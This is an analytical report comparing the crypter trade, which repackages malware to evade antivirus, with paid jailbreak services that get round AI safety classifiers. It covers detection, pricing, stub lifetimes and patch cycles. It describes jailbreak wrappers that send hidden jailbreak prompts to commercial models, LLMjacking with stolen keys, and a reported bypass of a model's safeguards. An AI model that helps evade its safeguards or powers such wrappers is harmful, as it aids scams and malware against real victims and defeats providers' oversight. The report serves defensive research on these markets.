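# Crypter services and paid jailbreak services: does evading AI safety classifiers follow the antivirus update cycle?

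## What crypters, jailbreaks and their detectors are, and the cycle being compared

A crypter is a tool that encrypts and repackages a program so that antivirus products do not recognise it. Criminals use crypters on malware that security companies already know. They can buy the tool or pay someone to process a single file. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets an answer its safeguards should have blocked, such as malicious code or the script for a scam. By 2024 criminals were selling jailbreaks too, often as chatbots.

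Crypter sellers and jailbreak sellers both depend on staying ahead of a detector. A crypter stops working when an antivirus company learns to recognise its output, and its seller then issues a new version. Similarly, when an AI company adjusts its safeguards to a jailbreak, the jailbreak stops working and its seller promises another. The crypter trade is much older, with a public record going back to at least 2009. If jailbreak services follow the same course, that record can be used to forecast how they will develop.

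### What an antivirus product checks

The oldest method is signature detection, which recognises a file by features already seen in known malware. *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers lecture notes, describes the process. A security company obtains a new sample and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Analysts pick out a sequence of bytes that seems unique to the sample. The company adds that sequence to its database, and the antivirus product on each customer's machine then looks for it in every file the user downloads, opens or saves. A correct signature is reliable and seldom produces a false positive, meaning a harmless file or request that a detector flags. But this method cannot protect customers until the company has found the malware, analysed it and distributed the signature.

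Antivirus makers therefore add methods that can catch a file nobody has seen before. A product may give a file points for suspicious traits, such as encrypted sections or an odd combination of system functions, and flag it if the total passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more malware but also flags more legitimate software, since many developers compress or scramble their programs. Behaviour detection recognises malware by what it does when it runs. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files and a keylogger has to capture keystrokes, whatever their code looks like on disk. Some malware tries to avoid behaviour detection by looking for signs of a sandbox, or by waiting hours or days before doing anything suspicious.

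### What a crypter changes

A crypter usually consists of a builder and a stub. The customer runs the builder to encrypt the malware. The stub is the part of the crypter's output that unpacks the malware when the output is run. Encryption can give the malware different bytes every time, but the computer has to be able to execute the stub directly, so the stub is the part that antivirus products are updated to recognise.

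In *Understanding Crypter-as-a-Service in a popular underground marketplace*, de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024) ran the Windows calculator through a crypter version from June 2022 that antivirus companies could already detect. No antivirus engine had flagged the original calculator, but 54 of 71 flagged the repackaged copy. The calculator was harmless, so the engines were most likely reacting to the stub. Once an engine recognises a stub, it can quickly detect any malware that uses it, and customers have to repackage their files with a new one.

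Sellers describe a file as fully undetected, or FUD, when no antivirus engine flags it at the time of sale. They can check this with a counter-antivirus service, a paid scanner that runs many antivirus engines on a file without sharing it with the antivirus companies. Prices on the forum that de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo studied began at about $20 for one file, and a stub private to one customer cost more than a shared one.

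The buyer wants a file that gets past antivirus software once, on a victim's machine. A "scantime" crypter hides the malware only while it sits on disk, while a "runtime" crypter also has to get it past defences that watch programs in memory. A signature that arrives after the malware has copied the victim's passwords does not undo the theft. A crypter can therefore be worth its price even if its stub is soon detected, provided the customer can get a new stub for the next campaign.

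### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

A commercial AI model normally runs on its provider's servers, or on servers the provider has approved, which allows checks before, during and after an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about the release of the company's Astra model, describes a combination of trained refusals, safety classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. For trained refusals, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The provider can retrain a classifier without changing the main model.

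Some classifiers read the question and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes this as a defence against obfuscation, where a user disguises harmful content so that the answer looks harmless on its own. It also describes a cascade, which runs a more computationally demanding check only on exchanges that an earlier check has flagged. The designers were trying to stop jailbreaks while keeping computation and false positives low enough for everyday use.

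False positives are a constraint on AI safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused the system to hand the conversation to a less capable model, though the same question later got a normal reply.

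Other checks run after the model has answered. In 2025 Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks that had passed through its systems. Providers can also restrict or ban accounts. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that the company tries to stop the person opening new ones. Antivirus companies have no close equivalent, because an attacker does not need an account with them to attack a customer's machine.

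### What a jailbreak buyer wants

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only material inside the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's reliability as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Breadth and reliability both matter commercially, since a customer who pays for a month of access will probably ask for more than one thing and will not want to keep retrying each request.

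According to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024), sellers of "jailbreak-as-a-service" offered an anonymous connection to a legitimate model, privacy, and a jailbreak guaranteed to work and updated to the latest working version. Many such products are jailbreak wrappers, paid chatbots that add a jailbreak to each request and forward it to another company's model. TrendAI examined one that its seller had presented as a new criminal AI model and found only an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI. Jailbreak wrappers are still on sale. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported research that traced a subscription chatbot for criminals to jailbroken access to the commercial model Grok.

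Some sellers supply forbidden answers in other ways. They may avoid a provider's checks altogether by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Or they may turn to LLMjacking, which means using or reselling AI access obtained through stolen keys, stolen accounts or unprotected servers. Stolen access does not by itself defeat a model's safeguards, but a ban then falls on somebody else's account.

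The buyer of a wrapper wants a service that works every day, which is harder to provide than a single undetected file. Every request goes through the model provider's systems, where a classifier may block it or an analyst may find it later, and a popular wrapper gives the provider more examples to learn from. A crypter customer, by contrast, can complete an attack before any defender has seen the file.

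### The update cycle in five measurements

In the update cycle, a product works until a defender detects and blocks it, and then its seller replaces it. Five aspects of the cycle can be measured in both markets.

1. Time until the defender sees the product. For a crypter, this runs from the first sale or use of a stub until an antivirus company has a sample. For a jailbreak, it runs until the provider has found an example, whether in its own logs or in a report from outside.
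2. Time until a fix is live. An antivirus company has to write a signature, test it and get it onto customers' machines. An AI provider has to change a classifier, the model or some other filter on its servers.
3. Share of products the fix stops. One signature may catch every file made with a shared stub and none made with a private one. A retrained classifier may block one wording or a whole family of jailbreaks.
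4. Time until the seller has a replacement, counted from the day the old product fails.
5. How the customer receives it. Crypter sellers commonly announce a new stub on a forum or a Telegram channel, and customers then process their malware again. The owner of a wrapper can change the hidden prompt on the server, and the customer need not do anything.

The first three largely determine a product's half-life, the time it takes for half of a set of evasion products to stop working. The last two determine how long customers go without a working product. A short half-life hurts a seller much less if a replacement is ready within hours.

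Published figures often cover only part of this cycle. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The model came out on June 9 and returned to general use with the new classifier on July 1, so the fix took about three weeks at most. But Anthropic suspended the model for most of that time because of a US export order, so the interval is a poor guide to normal practice. The 99% figure covers only attempts with one known technique, so it doesn't measure how many other jailbreaks the classifier stops or how quickly a seller would find the next one.

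### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that jailbreak services go through the same stages as crypters, at similar speeds and with the same winners. A service is winning if a paying customer can expect a working product on an ordinary day, and the defender is winning if it can expect to block that product. The weak form is that both markets go through the same cycle but at different speeds and with different weak points.

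The weak form has support from people who work on AI defences. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) compare AI protection with malware protection because neither can guarantee immunity from new attacks and both need several layers and a fast response. Their system at Cisco uses YARA, a tool for writing malware-detection rules, to recognise known attack prompts. They can release a YARA rule quickly, while a new detection model goes through days to weeks of staged checks because it might block legitimate work. This is good evidence that defenders have adopted the antivirus routine, but much weaker evidence about sellers, whom the paper does not study.

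In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) go further. They argue that developers patch the specific mechanism of a jailbreak and leave similar ones open, and they predict that attackers will stay ahead until models are designed to be safer from the start. They draw comparisons with software flaws and insecure internet protocols, so extending the argument to crypters is a further step. The argument also depends on jailbreaks taking few resources to make and defences taking many. Anthropic now says that its classifiers mean a successful jailbreak takes a lot of resources, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026. Anthropic is describing its own product, although it reports that US government testers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, both markets could follow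 the same update cycle, but the side that usually wins could be different in each.

A large gap at any one stage would count against the strong form. For example, it would fail if crypter sellers could rebuild a stub in hours but jailbreak sellers needed months to find another universal jailbreak, or if jailbreaks typically lasted many times longer than stubs. The weak form is harder to disprove because it requires only that the loop exist. It would be wrong if most jailbreak sellers disappeared after the first effective patch, or if patches seldom affected what they sold because they ran open-weight models on their own machines. A market in which sellers mainly replaced banned accounts would be a harder case. There would still be a loop, but sellers would be replacing access to the model, which only slightly resembles what a crypter does.

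The answer affects where AI providers should focus. Faster patches help most when sellers are slow to replace a blocked jailbreak. If sellers can replace it within hours, a provider may gain more from watching accounts, since a wrapper has to send its customers' requests through accounts the provider can close. Pursuing sellers makes the most sense if a few skilled people supply the jailbreaks that many others resell.

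## How crypter services are organised and sold

Crypter sellers usually run a service, with updates and customer support, because antivirus companies keep learning to recognise their stubs. Every victim receives a copy of the stub, and security companies share what they find. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a suspicious file for analysis, now spread detections faster than ever. A customer who emails a stub to thousands of people can therefore get it detected before another customer has used it.

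Customers mainly pay for the next stub. Supplying stubs was already steady work in December 2009, when a forum user quoted by Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, wanted someone to "crypt software every day, sometimes even a couple of times a day".

Some large criminal groups do this work themselves. IBM's threat research team, X-Force, found that the group behind the Trickbot malware had developed several new crypters by mid-2021 and set up a server to run them automatically. The group also seemed to be packing malware for two other operations, Emotet and IcedID. Krebs on Security reports that most serious criminals outsource the job because it is complex and slow. Forum adverts cover only the outsourced work.

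### The HackForums market

The most detailed data on the cheaper end of the trade come from HackForums, a public English-language forum with a marketplace for crypters. In April 2023, de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo collected 1,492 threads and 128,384 comments from it, covering 13 years. They then checked the 100 most viewed threads by hand because some sellers put their prices and features in images that software could not read reliably.

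The marketplace grew quickly after it opened in 2009. Activity dropped in 2011, when hackers leaked the details of nearly 200,000 forum users, and rose slightly in 2020. Only 15 of the 100 most viewed threads had been active since 2020. Older threads have had longer to collect views, so the top 100 probably overstates how much of the market is dormant.

About a quarter of the threads were requests. The researchers found them by searching for words such as "need" and "buy", a crude method because sellers use those words too. Only about 2% of users had started a thread, and almost two-thirds had commented on just one. This looks like a small group of sellers with many passing customers, although some commenters may never have bought anything.

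### Developers, salespeople and resellers

De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo divide the business into three jobs, all of which one person can do. A developer writes the crypter and replaces the stub when antivirus companies detect it. Salespeople advertise the product and deal with customers. The third job is to take the payments, keep them anonymous and launder the money. Sellers mostly accept cryptocurrency, though some take Amazon gift cards or PayPal.

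Some sellers said they were reselling crypters written by others. One user ran three of the 15 threads still active, and two of those seemed to advertise the same product. A reseller gives the developer some protection, since the developer never has to appear on the forum.

Reselling and rebranding also make crypters hard to count. Around 2015, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared two crypters, LightCore and DataScrambler, in *Examining the Cybercrime Underground, Part 1*. They had the same features, listed in the same order, and identical terms of service. Unit 42 concluded that one was a rebranding of the other, but could not tell whether the developer had changed identity or sold the code.

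The same problem affects newer surveys. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them* covers 24 sellers active in the year to May 2026, two of whom have the same price list. Intel 471's *A Briefing on Malware Crypting Services* (2024) found sellers advertising under several names to attract more attention, so the 24 sellers may represent fewer than 24 businesses.

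On HackForums, most sellers offered similar features at similar prices, so they competed on stub quality and customer support. They gave away free copies to build trust. Most advertised round-the-clock support, and they often edited the first post in a thread to show that the product was still active. Many posted a disclaimer forbidding customers to use the product illegally.

According to Recorded Future, a crypter seller may partner with a malware developer in return for kickbacks and a better reputation. The seller of ASMCrypt, a crypter that costs $3,000 a month, also rents out a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a victim's computer. Customers who rent the trojan for $5,000 a month can add the crypter for $2,000.

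### What a private stub costs

HackForums sellers offered three types of stub. A shared stub goes to all customers or to a fixed number of them. A generator varies a standard design to give each customer a partly different stub. A private stub supposedly goes to only one customer. The table gives some of the prices that de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo recorded for threads active since 2020.

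| Type of stub | Crypter | Lowest listed price | Highest listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Code Protector | $25 for one month | $65 for life |
| Shared | Flow Crypter Pro V7 | $39.95 for one month | $147 for life |
| Generated | ByteCrypter v3 | $35 for three months | $60 for life |
| Generated | AtillaCrypt V2 | $35 for one month | $120 for six months |
| Private | Flow Crypter Pro V7 | $20 for one file | $399 for three months |
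| Private | Raz Private Crypts | $25 for one file | $285 for 15 files |
| Private | BetaCrypt | $210 for one month | Not listed |

The researchers say a private stub always costs more than a shared one, sometimes ten times as much, but their table shows smaller gaps and an exception. Three months of Flow Crypter Pro would cost about $120 with a shared stub, at the monthly rate, and $399 with a private one. BetaCrypt's private stub costs about eight times as much per month as Code Protector's shared one. The exception is Data Encoder Crypter, which charged $60 for a month with a shared stub but $175 for 180 days with a private one, or less than $30 a month.

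A private stub costs more partly because the seller must do extra work for a single customer. It is also less likely to be recognised, since fewer people use it. *Crypter*, an encyclopedia entry by the security company Trend Micro, adds that separate stubs are easier to modify after detection, a process sellers call "cleaning".

At the expensive end, two sellers in Recorded Future's survey charge each customer $2,500 a month for a stub shared by up to five customers, or $6,000 for a private one. A shared stub with all five places filled brings in $12,500 a month, about twice as much as a private stub. The sellers may still offer private stubs because they cannot always find five customers, or because shared stubs need replacing so often that the extra income isn't worth the work.

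These sellers also charge more for faster replacement. They promise to clean a detected stub within 24–48 hours on the shared plan and within 24 hours on the private plan. A $12,000 package cuts this to 4–12 hours, and for $20,000 they promise a replacement immediately or within 4 hours. The packages include other features, such as a second stub, so the price of speed alone is unclear. But the sellers evidently expect a day's wait to cost some customers a lot of money.

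In the same survey, one seller charges $69.90 for a public stub and $150 for a private one, while another charges $30 for a basic stub and $1,000 for a private one. Sellers probably mean different things by "private". In late 2024, the seller of a crypter called Shanya promised each customer a "(relatively) unique stub", according to Sophos' *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks*.

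### Prices since 2011

Crypters became cheaper in the early 2010s. Trend Micro found that the price of a polymorphic crypter, which produces a different output each time, fell in the Russian underground from $100 in 2011 to $65 in 2013. The price of a simpler crypter with a stub and add-ons fell from $30–$80 to $10–$30. In July 2020, Recorded Future's *User-Friendly Loaders and Crypters Simplify Intrusions and Malware Delivery* found that subscriptions cost tens or hundreds of dollars a month and that sellers gave away older versions.

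More recent surveys have found a much wider range of prices. In Intel 471's 2024 sample of ten crypters, prices ran from $20 for one file to $6,000 for a month. In Recorded Future's 2026 survey, they start at about $30 for a file and reach $20,000 for the top package. The Australian Cyber Security Centre put the lowest price for a single automated job at $25 in September 2026.

The cheapest crypters have therefore stayed cheap, while researchers now also find services that cost thousands. The expensive services may not be new. VIP Crypt, which now costs $500 a week, was already operating in 2011, and researchers may have missed the most expensive services in earlier surveys. Trend Micro also gives its figures without a unit, such as per file or per month, so they are only roughly comparable with later ones.

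Prices for individual services have been fairly stable. VIP Crypt and ASMCrypt cost the same in 2026 as in 2024. So did the $6,000 plan from the seller of a crypter called Private Protector, one of the two with matching price lists. But Intel 471 listed that plan with two stubs at a time, and Recorded Future with one. If both descriptions are accurate, customers now get half as many stubs for the same money.

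### From downloaded programs to hosted services

Many HackForums sellers offered a lifetime licence for a program that customers ran themselves. BlackFog, a security company, notes that ByteCrypter customers needed a separate lifetime licence for each computer. Lifetime licences are awkward for a product that needs constant updates, because the seller has to keep supplying new stubs to a customer who has paid $60 and brings in no more money. Subscriptions and charges per file give the seller a reason to keep updating the product.

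Other sellers run the crypter on their own servers. BlackFog describes a website where customers paid $40 to have one file packed and kept undetected for a day, or up to $1,000 for 30 days with as many as three replacements a day. The site repacked the file automatically if popular antivirus products detected it. Customers never received the builder, so they could not copy or resell it, and the seller could change the stub without sending out a new program.

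Some hosted services sell a daily allowance of packed files. A week on SparkCrypt, for example, costs $120 for two files a day and $600 for eight. These customers presumably expect to repack their malware every day, whether or not the last version has been detected.

VIP Crypt has automated this further. Its seller says the service repacks each customer's file every ten minutes and can deliver the new copies to a server the customer controls. Customers of such a service no longer have to watch for an announcement and process their malware again. This makes it more like a jailbreak wrapper, except that a wrapper's new hidden prompt applies to every customer's next request, while a new stub does nothing for copies that customers have already sent to victims.

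### Packing services in use

Security companies often call these businesses "packer-as-a-service" (a packer is a tool that compresses or disguises a program). Since 2024 they have published several studies of packed files found in attacks, which give a better idea of how many people use a service than its adverts do.

Unit 42's *Crypted Hearts* examines HeartCrypt, which went on sale in February 2024 after about seven months of development. Customers sent their malware by private message, and the operator packed it for $20 and sent it back. In its first eight months, customers used HeartCrypt on more than 2,000 malicious files from about 45 malware families. At the advertised price, revenue would be at least $40,000, or about $5,000 a month. Actual revenue could be higher, because Unit 42 cannot have seen every file, or lower if the operator repacked detected files for free.

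Shanya has since taken over part of HeartCrypt's role among ransomware groups, according to Sophos. Its seller was advertising it near the end of 2024. By late April 2025, Sophos had found a Shanya-packed tool for disabling security software in an attack with the Medusa ransomware. Sophos later saw the tool most often in attacks by the Akira group. A new crypter can therefore reach ransomware groups within months, even though buyers care a lot about a seller's reputation.

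In data obtained from FUD Crypt's server, the research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel found 200 registered users and 334 packed files, according to *Hackers Use FUD Crypt to Generate Microsoft-Signed Malware* from Cyber Security News. The service's plans cost $800, $1,500 and $2,000 a month. If every user had paid for one month of the cheapest plan, the average cost would have been about $480 per file, far above HeartCrypt's $20, but many of the registered users probably never paid.

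FUD Crypt's operator also needed accounts with a Microsoft service that signs software, because Windows is less likely to warn a user about a signed program. The operator went through four accounts in six weeks and always had the next one ready before the last expired. Crypter sellers who offer signed files may therefore have to replace accounts as well as stubs. Jailbreak sellers who rely on commercial AI models face a similar task when a provider bans their accounts.

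Cruciferra, on sale since autumn 2025, is one of the busier recent services. Proofpoint's *Unpacking “Cruciferra”* describes dozens of email campaigns by unrelated criminal groups. Timestamps in files uploaded to VirusTotal suggest that customers were packing a new sample every few minutes during part of 9 July 2026. By comparison, Unit 42 found an average of just under ten new HeartCrypt samples a day. Proofpoint reports prices of $450 to $2,000 a month for Cruciferra, but Recorded Future found a shared plan for $145. Proofpoint believes the name covers several crypters, which might explain the difference.

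Estimates of sellers' income vary widely. Recorded Future estimates that VIP Crypt's seller made about $83,000 over 15 years, Private Protector's $167,000 over six years and ASMCrypt's $3.6 million over five years. The first two figures seem low. At current prices, $83,000 would pay for only about three years of a single VIP Crypt subscription. Private Protector's total is less than one continuous customer on the $2,500 plan would have paid over the six years, yet Intel 471 says that many criminals favour the service, including people associated with the Conti and Hive ransomware groups. The ASMCrypt figure is more plausible for an established business, since it equals the income from about 20 subscribers at $3,000 a month, though it may include income from the seller's trojan.

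### What adverts can prove

An advert is good evidence of the seller's asking price but weak evidence that the product works. Intel 471 warns that sellers freely describe their products as "fully undetected", even when this isn't accurate. Some sellers do disclose detections. When VIP Crypt's seller announced a new version in 2023, they reported that none of the 25 engines on one private scanner detected a packed file, but one of the 21 on another did. Another seller admitted that 4 of 21 engines detected the product's output when it ran.

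According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, sellers often include scan results because customers may not trust them otherwise. But the seller chooses which file to scan and when. A clean result is also weak evidence that a stub will still go undetected a week later. Old stubs can become widely detected, as with the old copy of ByteCrypter that 54 engines recognised.

Customer reviews can also be misleading. DataScrambler's seller told customers not to report detections in the sales thread, where other buyers would have seen them. Recorded Future describes a customer who paid $6,119 for a month of ASMCrypt and the seller's trojan, then complained that it took three weeks to get access. The customer got half the money back after deleting posts that the seller called false. ASMCrypt's seller had 120 endorsements and two negative ratings, but only ten confirmed transactions. Ten sales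 at these prices would bring in far less than the $3.6 million, so most of the seller's business must have left no confirmed transaction on the forum.

A high price doesn't guarantee original work. One seller charged $100 a file, or $5,000 a month for automated packing, and claimed to have packed ransomware for several well-known groups. Other forum users accused the seller of modifying publicly available software. Ukrainian police arrested a suspect in June 2024, and the service ended after running for more than three years.

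How long a crypter seller has stayed in business is better evidence of competence than its advertising. Krebs on Security reports that most crypter sellers soon go out of business, and Intel 471 found that only a few of the dozens it had seen over the years were still operating. Recorded Future assumes that all 24 sellers in its survey are technically competent, because poor ones would not last. That assumption is reasonable for VIP Crypt, which had been in business for 15 years, but much less convincing for a seller who had started only three months before the survey ended.

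HackForums is also only one part of the market. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo say that researchers need to study other forums, including those on the dark web, before generalising. All the products they found were for Windows. Recorded Future also found sellers who pack Android apps, although Sims's *Malware crypting services "aim to preserve payloads after exposure"* reports that the company found no adverts for macOS or Linux crypters. For a comparison with jailbreaks, differences in price matter more than differences in platform. Someone who looked only at HackForums would see subscriptions for $25 to $210 a month and miss the sellers who charge ransomware groups thousands of dollars.

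## How quickly a crypter is detected and replaced

The most expensive crypter subscriptions promise a new stub within hours, so sellers evidently expect some stubs to fail at short notice. How long a typical stub lasts is less clear. Researchers have scanned malware daily to count how many antivirus engines recognise it, and leaked messages and court records show how often some criminals repackaged their files. But none of this evidence covers a set of stubs from sale until half have failed, so any half-life is an estimate.

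### The life of one stub

A new stub normally starts with a clean result from a private scanner. How soon an antivirus company gets a copy depends mostly on how customers use the stub. A spam campaign can expose it on its first day, while a criminal who uses a private stub against a single company gives defenders far fewer chances to find it.

The antivirus company then has to find a feature that identifies the stub without flagging legitimate software. Crypter developers try to make this difficult. *ITG23 crypters highlight cooperation between cyber criminal groups* (Hammond, Villadsen and Mühr, 2022) notes that most crypters vary the stub's code from file to file, and that developers often build stubs from the source code of legitimate applications. The signature therefore has to be broad enough to match the next copy but not so broad that it blocks the real application.

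Sending out the finished signature can be much quicker. The antivirus maker Antiy (2023) released 84 updates to its detection database in the first week of July 2023, or about one every two hours. Customers' machines still have to fetch each update, but some products also consult the maker's servers during a scan. Thirteen of 36 desktop products gave different results when they scanned the same files online and offline. A product that consults the maker's servers may recognise a new stub before its next update arrives.

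One company's detection may also spread to others. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews earlier research in which many engines' results followed those of a leading product. One team rescanned 14,000 files every day for more than a year and found five groups of engines that tended to change their verdicts at similar times. Either copying or shared lists of malicious files would explain this. In both cases, if one major product detects a seller's stub, several others may soon detect it too.

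The seller learns that a crypter has been detected from customers' complaints or routine scans, and a developer then alters the stub until it passes again. In leaked messages from June 2021, a manager in Trickbot, a large group, explained that its developers no longer packed files by hand and spent their time updating and cleaning stubs. The manager made the files on an automated server and checked each one before handing it over. If a file came out "dirty", a developer cleaned the stub and the manager checked it again. The group could therefore replace some stubs before a customer received a detectable file.

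Finally, customers have to repackage their malware and distribute the new copy. Criminals can replace the file behind a download link after sending it, but they cannot change an attachment already in a victim's inbox.

### The ByteCrypter test

A customer who keeps using an old stub can make a program more likely to be detected. The June 2022 version of ByteCrypter caused 54 of 71 engines to flag the Windows calculator. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo also used it to repackage a Monero cryptocurrency miner that many antivirus products already treat as malware. Detections of the miner rose from 22 of 68 engines (32%) to 36 of 66 (55%).

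The crypter had therefore made a suspicious file more conspicuous. Only three engines that had flagged the original miner missed the repackaged copy, while 14 that had passed the original flagged the copy. (Those changes would give 33 detections, three short of the reported total. The set of engines differed between scans, which may account for the gap.)

More engines flagged the repackaged calculator than the repackaged miner, which suggests that they had come to detect the old stub itself. Hammond and colleagues found similar evidence with the Trickbot group's crypters. Antivirus products often mistook one malware family for another when both used the same crypter, which suggests that the products were recognising the wrapper.

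However, some engines might have flagged the calculator in any unfamiliar wrapper. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) explains that antivirus products often flag harmless files packed with crypters because criminals use crypters so often. Running the calculator through a fresh stub would have shown how many of the 54 engines had been updated to recognise the old one. The researchers who tested the calculator left that comparison to future work because they did not have the current version of ByteCrypter, which its seller claimed was still undetected.

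The test also does not show how quickly antivirus companies detected the crypter. The researchers scanned an old version that the companies already knew, and the companies could have learned to recognise it within a day or after several months. The result also does not show how well the latest stub was evading detection for paying customers at the time.

### How long antivirus companies take

Botacin and colleagues measured how detection changed over time, though their data are now old. Between August 2017 and December 2018, they collected new malware, submitted files that VirusTotal had never seen, and rescanned each file daily for 30 days. On the day of collection, fewer than half of the Windows programs were detected by any antivirus engine. In the worldwide collection, the share detected reached 55% within four days, about 65% by day 23 and 100% by day 29.

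The 100% figure largely reflects how the researchers selected files. They counted only files that at least one engine detected on day 30, so the curve had to end at or near 100%, and any file that escaped every engine for the whole month was excluded. Still, at least half of the files they counted had lost their "fully undetected" status within four days of collection, though the files may have been in use for some time before they were collected.

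Losing a clean scan result matters more to a seller's advertising than to most customers, who can usually tolerate detection by one obscure engine. Botacin and colleagues found that overall detection rates differed by no more than about 10% between the first and last days. A stub can therefore lose its clean result within days while its chance of getting past any particular product changes much less.

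Detection also rose only slightly in more recent data. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024), Haq, Abhishta and colleagues collected daily VirusTotal results over 90 days for 1,500 files that users had submitted to MalwareBazaar, a malware-sharing site, between 10 and 17 November 2023. On average, about 64% of engines flagged a file on the first day of the study and almost 69% after 30 days, with no significant improvement after that.

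These results could make antivirus companies look slower than they are. When the daily checks began on 21 November, the newest files had already been on MalwareBazaar for four days and the oldest for 11. Many engines may have started detecting them in that time. The checks probably recorded the slower companies' responses, after the fastest had finished.

Engines that had missed a file by then mostly went on missing it. The average share of engines that failed to flag a file fell from about 36% to 31%, so only about one in seven of those misses was corrected. Engines also differed widely in Haq and colleagues' larger collection of 635,478 files. Nine of 87 detected more than 95% of files on average across the 20 most common malware families, but the median engine detected only 72%. A stub may therefore stop working against one product within days but keep working against another for months.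 Criminals whose victims use a weak product may not need to replace a stub as soon as the leading products start detecting it.

An engine can also stop detecting a file it used to recognise. Botacin and colleagues found that more than half of the files lost a detection at least once during the month, although most later regained their detections. In the year-long test of 14,000 files, at least one engine changed its verdict after day 50 on about 91% of them. A detected stub might briefly work again against some products, but a customer could hardly rely on that when planning a campaign.

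Both studies relied on VirusTotal, whose engines can differ from the products on people's computers. In a comparison of 36 products, 25 caught more malware on VirusTotal than in their desktop versions. That would let stubs go undetected for longer on victims' machines than these studies suggest. But according to Haq and colleagues, VirusTotal's engines mostly check for known malicious files, so VirusTotal may miss malware that a desktop product would stop once it started running.

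### How often criminals repackage

Repackaging is easier to measure, because each repackaged copy is a different file. The earliest detailed figures come from August 2010, when automated software repeatedly downloaded malware from pay-per-install services, which criminals paid to put their programs on other people's computers. On average, the criminals repackaged each malware family at least once every 11 days. For the ten most common families, excluding malware kits that several criminals might share, the average was 6.5 days.

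The ten families varied widely around this average. One did not change at all during the month, and the median time between changes was just under three days. A fake antivirus program called Security Suite changed more than twice a day, while the spam program Rustock changed about every two days. Another service, Zlob, could already produce a new copy of its downloader on demand, and supplied 27 different files in response to 27 consecutive requests.

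Court records describe a similar pace a few years later. In June 2021 a US jury convicted Oleg Koshkin, who ran a crypting service for the Kelihos botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam and spread ransomware. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet*, Koshkin helped develop a system that let the botnet's operator repackage the malware "multiple times each day". The FBI dismantled the botnet in 2017, so this evidence is also dated.

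By 2021 the Trickbot group was packing files in bulk. One of its customers took batches of 30 to 100 files. An August status message listed 39 packed files for the IcedID and BazarLoader malware alone, though the period it covered is unclear. The ten-minute cycle that VIP Crypt's seller advertised in 2026 is far faster than the average rates recorded in 2010.

Criminals may repackage malware more often than its stubs fail. When repackaging is automatic, they can do it as a precaution, or give each group of victims a different file so that one detection does not expose them all. A new file may also contain an old stub, so one signature might have caught all 27 copies from Zlob. But a customer who has to pay and wait for each new file has good reason to keep using the old one until it stops working.

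A crypter's design can last much longer than an individual stub. In 2023, IBM Security X-Force's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* re-examined the 13 crypters that the company had linked to the Trickbot group a year earlier. One of them, Dave, dated from at least 2019 and was still in heavy use. Its developers introduced a new variant in May 2022 and made further substantial changes in January and April 2023. Another, Hexa, appeared in late 2021 and received an update in mid-2022, and a related crypter called Snow replaced it that December.

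Criminals used other crypters more briefly. Charm was in use mainly from August to October 2021, and Error was prominent only from late November 2021 to January 2022. Both were among the eight of 13 crypters that disappeared in the first half of 2022. IBM Security X-Force suggests that the disappearances were connected to upheaval within the group, which had suffered leaks of its internal messages and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so they shouldn't all be attributed to antivirus detection.

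### What prices imply about a stub's life

Price lists also give a rough estimate of how often malware needs repackaging. On HackForums, a private stub from Flow Crypter Pro cost $20 for one file or $399 for three months, so the subscription cost about as much as 20 single files, or one every 4.5 days. A customer with one piece of malware would save money by subscribing only if it needed repackaging more often than that.

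This is an inference from the prices, since the seller did not give an expected lifetime. It assumes that subscribers could repackage as often as they liked, which the researchers' price table does not specify, and that single files came with equally good stubs and support. The break-even rate also depends on the number of files, so a customer with three pieces of malware would break even by repackaging each one about every two weeks.

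The table repeats the calculation for services in Intel 471's 2024 sample, using a 30-day month and the same assumptions.

| Service | Price of one file | Subscription | Interval at which the subscription breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Crypter Pro V7, private stub | $20 | $399 for three months | 4.5 days |
| Unnamed crypter on the Cracked forum | $100 | $700 for one week | 1 day |
| The same crypter | $100 | $2,500 for one month | 1.2 days |
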